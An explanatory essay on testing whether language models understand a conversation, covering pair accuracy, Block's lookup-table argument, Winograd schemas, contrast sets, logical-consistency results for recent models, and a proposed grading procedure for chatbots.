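The reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested aren't this simple, because a score made up of two separate terms would produce no average penalty for random prompts. A grader that checks only whether a reply is on topic would produce that penalty, but it would still fail to choose between the desserts, since both are on topic. Researchers can test for this by having the grader score both desserts after both conversations and calculating its pair accuracy.

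## What dependence on the conversation shows about understanding

A chatbot or grader with high pair accuracy takes account of what the user stated, but it may or may not understand the user. One argument for connecting taking account with understanding comes from Garfinkel's colleague Harvey Sacks, who studied recordings of ordinary talk.

### The next turn as a display of understanding

*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) argues that each turn shows how its speaker understood the turn before. If one person makes a remark and another apologizes, the apology shows that the second person took the remark as a complaint. If that was a mistake, the first speaker can correct it at once. Researchers can also find out how someone understood a remark by looking at what that person said next, which the paper calls a "proof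 procedure."

One test of understanding is whether a reply would have changed if the other person had said something different. If it wouldn't have, it can't show any understanding of what they said. It may still seem to, because people hear a turn as a response to the one before unless something signals otherwise. This is why Garfinkel's students heard a random "no" as an answer to their question.

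A reply may depend on what was said and still show little understanding. Mondada (2011), in *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction*, recounts an example that Sacks invented for his lectures. One person asks where another is staying and hears "Pacific Palisades". Responding "oh Pacific Palisades" only claims understanding, while "oh at the west side of town" demonstrates it. Both responses depend on what was said, since both would have been different if the answer had been "Pasadena". But ELIZA could have produced the repetition, while the description requires knowing where the place is. A good test question should therefore require the model to use a fact, not just repeat it.

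### When the same reply is right

A competent speaker can be right to give the same reply after two different conversations. Suppose one traveller's passport expired last year and another's expires next week. If both ask whether they can use it for a trip next month, the answer to each is no. Even "uh huh" can show some understanding. Mondada cites Emanuel Schegloff, Sacks's co-author, who holds that a listener who says it partway through a story shows that they understand the speaker hasn't finished.

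One reply that ignores the conversation doesn't show a general inability. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block points out that an intelligent being might be paralysed, or might believe that acting intelligently is against its interest. People also reply badly when they misread a sentence or get bored. Block therefore distinguishes a disposition, which is what a system will do when it receives an input, from a capacity, which is what it would do if its internal conditions were also right. A failed test shows only that the system lacked the disposition at the time.

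Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote groups of five related questions and called a model consistent on a group only if it answered all five correctly. GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 60.3% of groups with its reasoning setting at "none" and on 85.4% at "high", so a test at "none" alone would have missed much of its ability.

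More reasoning doesn't always help. On questions about what is true of all or some members of a category, the larger GPT-5.4 was consistent on 92% of groups with reasoning set to "none" and 20% with it set to "high". At "high", it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions and was wrong every time. Anyone who tested only at "high" would have badly underestimated the model.

Understanding therefore requires dependence only in a limited sense. Over many conversations that call for different replies, a speaker who understands them should usually reply differently. If a model keeps failing to do so under several settings, that is good evidence that it doesn't understand the facts in question.

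### Block's look-up machine

Block's main argument is that even perfect dependence on the conversation isn't enough for intelligence. He argues against defining conversational intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks. This includes remarks that nobody actually makes, so a system meets the definition only if it would also have replied sensibly had the conversation gone differently.

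Block then describes a machine that meets it by using a list of conversations. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing all those in which one side's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say.

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B.
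3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its next sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

This machine would pass every test of context dependence, with a pair accuracy of 100%. The programmers have listed conversations about a nut allergy and an egg allergy as separate entries, each with a suitable dessert. They have also included a suitable reply to every rewording.

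Yet Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are excellent and depend on his opponents' moves, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had arisen by a cosmic accident rather than been written by programmers, because all it does is search the list.

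He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, though he doesn't claim that the processing must resemble a human's. He also thinks that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would belong to the machine rather than to its designers.

### The impossible size of the table

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives

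(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, arrives at a far larger number. He allows messages of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, and estimates that a judge could type about 10³⁶⁷ different messages at each turn. His paper puts the size of the whole table at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries, although 50 exchanges at 10³⁶⁷ messages each would come to 10¹⁸³⁵⁰.

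Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim even if it is physically impossible. He also suggests that a smaller vocabulary and some of ELIZA's tricks might shrink the table. McDermott answers that such tricks would not shrink it much, and that a program that could do without most of the table would have to solve the hard problems of AI.

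The size of the lookup table matters more if behaviour is evidence of intelligence rather than its definition. McDermott reports that the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot take this view of Alan Turing's test. In their reading, Turing claimed only that in the actual world, where no such table can exist, a machine that does well in the test thinks. This also seems the right way to read tests of context dependence. If a model replies well to thousands of new conversations, it can't be looking up whole conversations, so it must be using a more compact method.

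But a published test contains few conversations. Gu and Chen's test has 1,750 questions, so a lookup table with 1,750 rows would be enough to answer them all correctly. Block's argument therefore applies fully to a model that has memorized a test's questions and answers, which can happen in practice.

Others have proposed adding a condition to the definition. Daniel Dennett suggested that sensible replies count as intelligence only if the system avoids a search that grows explosively with the length of the conversation. McDermott reports that Dowe and Hajek similarly require a program of reasonable size that has compressed its information about the world. Block points out that Dennett's condition concerns internal processing, so accepting it concedes Block's main point.

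Block also doubts that doing without a growing table is enough to make a machine intelligent. He imagines a computer that works out a person's replies by calculating the motion of every particle in the person's body. He thinks this computer still isn't intelligent, though he admits he hasn't fully argued for this. The example is less convincing than the table, because this computer tracks everything that happens in a thinking brain.

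McDermott himself replies that the table might be intelligent after all. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing calculations with stored results. If scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle do this until only a table remained. McDermott argues that we should grant this faster version whatever mental states we would grant the original program. A defender of Block could answer that all the thinking would have gone into filling the table, and that none happens when someone consults it.

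Tests of dependence can be useful even if this dispute isn't settled. Both sides can agree that a reply is better evidence of understanding when it depends on the conversation, and that memorized replies are poor evidence.

### Winograd schemas

A stricter test requires replies to change when the meaning changes and to stay the same when only the wording does. *Winograd schemas* test the first requirement. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, which determine what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the original example, from 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but it refers to the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated".

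The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs as a test of AI in 2010 and required that simple word associations not give the answer away. A sentence about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going fast breaks this rule, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The pairing removes many other shortcuts. For instance, a program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right in only one sentence of each pair.

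At the only competition, in 2016, six programs tried 60 pronoun problems that were meant to be about as hard as the schemas but didn't come in pairs, and the best scored 58%. In November 2019, a language model answered 90.1% of 273 schema sentences correctly, compared with about 95% for people. This score counts each sentence separately, and if each of the model's errors fell in a different pair, it would have answered both sentences correctly in about 80% of pairs.

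Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's creators, concluded that solving the schemas doesn't show common sense. They cite a study that attributed models' success to lax scoring, leftover shortcuts and training data that contained relevant text. In 37 of the 273 sentences, simple associations were enough to choose the right noun. One sentence is about a man who has sold his house, bought a new one and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". A Google search in 2021 reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and 2 for "moving out of his new house". Models that chose the right noun often failed to give or recognize the right explanation.

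The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this outcome in a 2011 email to Davis, who wrote most of the schemas. He expected people to find clever techniques for this one kind of problem without making progress on understanding. Another researcher had asked the creators whether they would be convinced of a system's intelligence if it passed the test. It was a good question, because a test can't provide evidence of understanding if its creators would explain away any success.

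Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, tested the other half of the requirement by rewording sentences from WinoGrande, a larger collection of similar problems on which GPT-4 had scored 87.5% and people 94%. All ten open models they tested did worse on the reworded sentences, by 6 to 12 percentage points. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, for example, fell from 78% to 70%.

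Rewording may not explain the whole drop. The team moved the missing word to the end of each sentence, which also changed the score from the probability of the text after the missing word to the probability of the word itself. The models also date from 2022 to 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

Models may also score well because they have memorized the test sentences. Gevers and colleagues cite findings that 58.2% of the original schema sentences appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. In their own checks, however, memorization had little effect on WinoGrande scores.

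### Contrast sets and families of questions

Small edits can also turn an existing test into a stricter one. A *contrast set* is a test question plus slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, a model passes a set only if it answers every version correctly. On a reading test involving numbers, one model scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, and passed 39% of the sets.

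The clearest failure came from a program that analyses grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, that phrase belongs to "demanded". The program had scored 95.7% on a standard test, but it passed only 17.3% of the sets built from such sentences. It was mostly relying on the words before the phrase and ignoring the phrase itself.

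These results are from 2020, and today's models are far better, but the paper's warning still applies. A contrast set can reveal a fault, but it can't show that a model has none, because nobody can write every possible edit.

Gu and Chen tested both halves of the requirement in each of their 350 groups of questions. A typical group starts with a simple question, such as whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that rain makes the ground wet. Some versions keep the answer the same, for instance by using a double negative or the passive voice. Another asks whether the ground is *not* wet, which reverses the answer. One kind of rewording replaces "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The table shows results from April 2026.

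| Model | Original question right | All five versions right | Right on original and contrapositive | Right on original and passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The best model was almost perfectly consistent, so language models can meet the stricter demand, at least on short logic questions. GPT-5.4-mini could not, although no model scored higher on the original questions. The passive voice hardly affected it, which suggests that it had trouble with logic and negation rather than with unfamiliar wording in general.

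But the difference between the first two columns exaggerates the inconsistency. "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" is harder than the plain question, and Gu and Chen didn't test whether people also make more mistakes on it. Requiring all five answers in a group to be right also lowers the score. A model that was right 95% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would meet that standard in only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the groups.

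### A grading procedure

These ideas can be combined into a procedure for grading a chatbot.

1. Collect user messages that need the history. Show each message to people without the history, and drop it if they can still answer correctly.
2. Write three histories for each message. One contains the original fact, another changes that fact so that a different reply is right, and the last rewords the original fact without changing its meaning. Have people who didn't write the histories check the right answers.
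3. Run the model on each history, and run the original history at least twice to measure resampling noise.
4. Calculate pair accuracy from the original and the changed fact.
5. Sort the failures into *missing dependence*, which is context insensitivity, and *wrong dependence*, where the reply changed in the wrong way or for the wrong reason.

In the earlier choice between almond biscuits and meringues, the reworded history might be "My girlfriend can't eat nuts." The two replies in a pair can combine in four ways.

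| Reply after "nut allergy" | Reply after "egg allergy" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meringues | Biscuits | Both right |
| Meringues | Meringues | Missing dependence |
| Biscuits | Biscuits | Missing dependence |
| Biscuits | Meringues | Wrong dependence |

A model's refusals to choose should be counted separately from its wrong answers. GPT-5.4 often answered "Cannot be determined", and counting those answers as ordinary errors would hide an unusual problem that might be easy to fix.

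Now suppose that two models try 100 such items, all with two options. These results are invented.

| Result per 100 items | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 70 |
| Missing dependence | 26 | 10 |
| Wrong dependence (options reversed) | 4 | 20 |
| Choice changed when the original history was rerun | 8 | 6 |
| Choice changed when the original fact was reworded | 9 | 22 |

Both models have a pair accuracy of 70%. On single replies, C is right 83% of the time ((2 × 70 + 26) / 200 = 0.83) and D is right 75% of the time. You can't tell from either score that the models have different faults.

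Model C's main fault is that it often gives the same reply after both facts. Its choice changed 9 times after rewording and 8 times when the prompt was rerun unchanged, so there is no sign that it is sensitive to wording. Model D usually reacts to the history, but often wrongly. Rewording changed its choice 22 times, compared with 6 for a rerun, and it reversed the options in 20 pairs. Noise would rarely cause a reversal in a pair the model normally gets right, because both replies would have to go wrong at once.

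Model D's reversals may occur because it matches words, choosing almond biscuits when it reads "nut" and meringues when it reads "egg". To check this, a tester could replace the allergies with "she loves nuts" and "she loves eggs". A model that matches words would now be right, while one that uses the meaning would reverse its earlier choices. Testers can check for other kinds of wrong dependence in the same way, such as following the position of the last answer or a value the user has withdrawn.

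A hundred items give only a rough grade. Gu and Chen use a standard formula for the 95% margin of error of a proportion p measured on n items:

margin = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 70% on 100 pairs, the margin of error is 9 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 requires about 323 pairs. For most of the contrast sets, an edit took a researcher one to three minutes. At that rate, writing a changed fact and a rewording for 323 items would take 11 to 32 hours, plus time to find suitable conversations and check the answers.

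The items should also be new, and at least some should stay private so that later models can't memorize them. Davis wrote 60 more Winograd schemas in 2015 and, as of 2022, had never published them.
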